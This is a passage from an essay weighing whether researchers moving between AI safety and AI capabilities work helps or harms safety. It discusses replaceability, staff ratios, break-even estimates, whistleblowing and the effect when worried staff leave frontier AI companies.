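The top row dates Bengio's move to the launch of LawZero and Schulman's to May 2024. The third row is biased slightly towards safety, because the moves in the other column start in 2024. The last row is also biased towards safety, because some of the reassigned staff may go back to pretraining.

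The named cases lean slightly towards capabilities, and a single decision by one company's managers outweighs all of them combined. That decision was not a result of hiring, though. If we care only about whether people change fields when employers compete for them, the bottom row is irrelevant, and so are the moves that Sutskever, Weng and Schulman made into safety inside OpenAI. That leaves Bengio as the only named person in the first column, and no employer hired him away from anyone.

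A count of moves also doesn't show how long people stay. Schulman and Weng had spent most of their careers outside safety, worked in it for between nine months and about two years, and left. Each appears once in both columns, so their moves cancel out in the count. Of the four people who moved into safety work, only Bengio is clearly still doing it.

Both columns are far from complete. Researchers who leave safety for a better offer seldom announce it, and neither do ordinary engineers who move the other way. The press doesn't report it when a programmer leaves a post-training team to build test software at METR, yet safety teams look for such people. Some of their hires must come from capabilities teams, while others come from ordinary software companies and never worked on frontier models.

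The named cases could be a small fraction of the moves into safety. Stephen McAleese counted 300 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If a tenth of the 300 extra people had previously done capabilities work, 30 people would have moved into safety, many times the number in the table. If 3% of an average of 450 researchers had left for capabilities jobs each year, about 40 would have moved the other way over the three years. Both percentages are guesses, and modest changes to either would reverse the net flow.

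Safety employers already have the data to replace half of this guesswork, in their applicants' CVs. Without naming anyone, METR, FAR AI, Redwood Research and the companies' alignment teams could each publish how many technical staff they hired in a year and how many of those came directly from capabilities work. Movement in the other direction is harder to measure, because pretraining and post-training teams would have to publish how many of their recruits came from safety work.

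## Does it matter for safety if a researcher moves to capabilities work?

A safety researcher who joins a capabilities team could do harm because her safety research may stop and AI may become more capable sooner. The size of each effect depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not.

### Would someone else have done the job?

Suppose a pretraining team has one open post. A safety researcher would do 100 units of work a year in it and the runner-up would do 90, so hiring her gains the team only 10 units. If the runner-up then does 90 units a year at a rival company, replacing someone who would have done 80 and now leaves frontier AI, the two companies together get 190 units instead of 170, so her move adds 20.

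This assumes the companies have a fixed number of posts. If they hire everyone who is good enough, she adds all 100. 80,000 Hours leans towards this second view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), because high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. It adds that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate. It also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it otherwise.

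The argument that someone else would do the capabilities job anyway is weak for the researchers companies want most. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best researchers as being in extraordinarily short supply. The argument works better for a junior engineer who narrowly beat several similar applicants.

Safety researchers also differ in how easily they can be replaced. If a junior researcher leaves a nonprofit that rejects most of its applicants, another junior can probably take over. A senior researcher is much harder to replace, and the nonprofit may also lose the junior positions she supervised. Even a good successor might not continue her research, since leading alignment researchers often pursue quite different ideas.

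### The ratio argument

Some defenders of safety fellowships accept that a few fellows will end up in capabilities work, but argue that safety still gains because it is the smaller field. One gives a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. Safety staff grow by 50% and capabilities staff by only 5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The example assumes an even split, which is much worse for safety than the 8:1 split in its favour that MATS reports for its alumni.

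This argument applies only to newcomers, so it isn't a reason to worry less about people who switch. If 500 of the original safety researchers moved to capabilities, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would be 10,500 to 500, or 21 to 1.

A programme can also improve the ratio very easily. One that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would still lower it slightly, to 9.9 to 1. Few people worried about AI would want to fund that programme, because they also care about how fast AI is advancing.

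If dangerous AI were another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work away, 10,000 researchers would get there in 10 years, and 10,500 would get there in about nine and a half. In the fellowship example, safety researchers would do about 14,300 researcher-years of work before then instead of 10,000, but they would have almost six months less time. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether safety research needs more people or more years.

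*A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model to show how speeding up AI in exchange for more safety research could be a terrible trade. Suppose aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help. If the AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. If it arrives two years sooner, they have only 24 years and can't finish those four tasks, even if all 900 of the shareable years get done in exchange.

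The conclusion depends on the 25-year figure, which is invented. If the longest task took 10 years, the same trade would be excellent. According to the note, long tasks are likely because new theories often need years of thought, and sometimes a new generation of researchers, while many people can test existing models at once.

AI itself might shorten the long tasks. Carlsmith thinks that, unless alignment turns out to be easier than expected, the best hope is for AI systems below superintelligence to do a great deal of the research quickly. But he thinks nobody should be making this bet with everyone's lives. One expert in the 80,000 Hours collection gives an example of how AI's help might come too late. Suppose a problem would take 20 years to solve without advanced AI and 10 years with it, but the world has only 5 years after such AI arrives. Researchers could do only half the work in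 those 5 years, so they would need to have spent 10 years on the problem beforehand.

Faster progress could also reduce some risks. If companies slow down now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress may be more sudden, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. Another expert notes that if advanced AI arrives earlier, fewer developers may be competing to build it. Anyone who finds these arguments convincing will worry less about extra capabilities researchers, whatever the ratio.

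The six-month estimate is probably too high, because 5% more people rarely produce 5% more progress. Researchers have to share computing power and wait for each other's results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers an extreme version of this problem, in which limits on parallel research slow or prevent explosive technological progress after AI automates research.

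### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

In a 2023 post by Ryan Kidd, MATS estimated a break-even figure of 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers for each extra safety fellow. The forum commenter who gave the 8 to 1 ratio in 2026 put the figure closer to 100, but thought 10 "isn't crazy". One of the 80,000 Hours experts wrote that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, by speeding up alignment and slowing down AI. That implies a break-even figure of about 1.

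Let $s$ be the good a researcher does each year in safety, and $c$ the harm she would do in capabilities. If nobody replaces her and her capabilities work is all additional, the cost of her move is

$$s + c = s\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $k = s/c$ is the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. The table sets $s$ at 1.

| Break-even figure ($k$) | Safety work lost | Harm from capabilities work | Share of the cost due to lost safety work |
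|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

If MATS is roughly right, nearly all the harm comes from losing the safety researcher, and where she goes hardly matters. Leaving alignment to write software for hospitals does almost as much damage as leaving for a capabilities team. If the break-even figure were 1, leaving for the hospital job would do only half as much damage.

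None of these figures comes with a calculation. Kidd's reasons were that most capabilities research is irrelevant and that safety has more easy discoveries left. The second reason should weaken as the safety field grows, but the later estimate was higher. The commenter didn't explain why, but may have thought that one more capabilities researcher makes less difference now that the companies have so many.

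The word "typical" is a bigger problem, because a fellow whom Anthropic hires for pretraining isn't a typical capabilities researcher. One of the 80,000 Hours experts argued that an extra person makes little difference because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more is only 1/6,000 of the total. But most of those authors weren't training frontier models. If 500 people in the world did the pretraining research that matters most (an invented number), one more would be 1/500 of that group, a share 12 times as large. If a pretraining researcher also did 12 times the average harm, a safety researcher who offsets 10 typical capabilities researchers would offset less than one pretraining researcher. A safety researcher who offsets 100 typical capabilities researchers would offset about eight.

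The effect on safety could depend a good deal on the kind of work the researcher moves to. 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling up models does the most to bring forward transformative AI, and that fine-tuning and applications usually do less. A move to pretraining would therefore be more worrying than a move to a product team, even though a career survey would count both as capabilities or product work.

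### Can a worried researcher do good on a capabilities team?

These calculations assume that a researcher on a capabilities team does nothing for safety. She might persuade her colleagues, report dangers, or become senior enough to influence decisions. The experts in the 80,000 Hours collection disagree sharply about whether these possibilities make such a job worth taking.

One expert thinks safety researchers should spread out across the field, because much of their benefit comes from influencing other people in it. Another calls employees part of an organisation's "conscience", but advises them to spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well, because criticism from a high performer is more persuasive. An expert who hopes that companies will learn to trust each other suggests a threshold, though it's hard to see how anyone would measure it. In this expert's view, capabilities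 work is worthwhile for someone who can honestly make a 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, but perhaps not for someone who can reduce it by only 0.1%.

On the other side, one expert thinks the harm from hastening dangerous AI completely outweighs any influence on colleagues. Another would support taking a very senior capabilities job to lobby for safety, but not a junior one.

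Joe Rogero, a critic of the frontier companies, goes further. When software engineers ask him whether to work at one, he always says no, even to those who want safety jobs. He argues that most safety work there enables or excuses further scaling, and that the pressure to build stronger models distorts what staff think and say. His more specific objections vary in strength:

- **The companies do more harm than good.** Carlsmith replies that this wouldn't settle whether a particular person should work at one, since that person's own work could still be good. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. But he was defending his own job, helping to design Claude's character, and his reply is much less help to someone joining a pretraining team, whose main contribution is a stronger model.
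- **Staff can gain experience elsewhere.** Rogero thinks anyone good enough for a frontier company can already do good research somewhere else, and that the companies offer little mentoring. This may be true of experienced engineers. For juniors it is doubtful, because safety nonprofits are short of supervisors too.
- **Insiders will rarely be able to blow the whistle.** Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and the evidence may not convince outsiders. However, insiders can expose simpler kinds of misconduct. OpenAI stopped using equity to keep former staff quiet after a public outcry in 2024.
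- **No newcomer can slow a company down.** Rogero is probably right about newcomers, but senior researchers seem to have had some success since.

Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and sources told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. The researchers probably deserve some credit, but we can't tell how much.

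Researchers have influence over a company when they are hard to replace. A researcher therefore can't easily argue both that her capabilities work makes no difference, because someone else would do it, and that the company will listen to her for fear of losing her. The harder she is to replace, the more power she has, but the more her work is probably speeding up AI.

A researcher who moves to capabilities work may also adopt her colleagues' views. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in 2024 because he believed in its mission, doing reinforcement learning research, and later leading a research infrastructure team. He came to think that if staff believe Anthropic is the company most likely to do good, they can more easily justify compromising on safety to keep it ahead. He already had doubts when he left in 2026, but was surprised by how much his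 views shifted over the next three months as he talked to people outside the company.

But working at a company doesn't always make people less worried, and staff can evidently stay worried for years while they keep building AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was describing AI developers in general, and long-serving staff may have been more worried than most when they joined. He also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

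### What happens if the most concerned staff leave?

If worried people avoid capabilities teams or resign from them, the people on those teams will be less worried on average. Some people in the field call this "evaporative cooling", because a liquid cools as its hottest molecules escape. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom would support delaying a dangerous model. If 100 of those 300 resign, and only 10 of their 100 replacements would support a delay, support falls from 30% to 21%. The company might then release a model that its original staff would have stopped.

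This is a reason for worried people to stay at a company, but not necessarily to leave its safety team. A researcher who transfers from alignment to pretraining at the same company doesn't change the share of its staff who are worried. She may make the pretraining team a little more cautious, but she also makes the alignment team smaller.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the effect has limits. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the company lost nearly half of its staff working on long-term safety in 2024, but two years later its researchers were still challenging executives. Some may have become worried only after seeing what newer models could do. The remaining staff might have had more influence if their colleagues had stayed.

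Leaving can also draw public attention to AI risk in a way that staying can't. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team. Some of that attention came from the heads of AI companies calling for a slowdown in the same week, rather than from the resignation.

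Coxon's warning was also more credible because people who had stayed at Anthropic supported it. Marks and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed some of Coxon's claims within days. Without their support, Anthropic could more easily have dismissed him as a disgruntled former employee who had been there for only four months. If they had resigned with him, the warning might have drawn even more attention, but Anthropic would have lost two of the people best placed to act on it.
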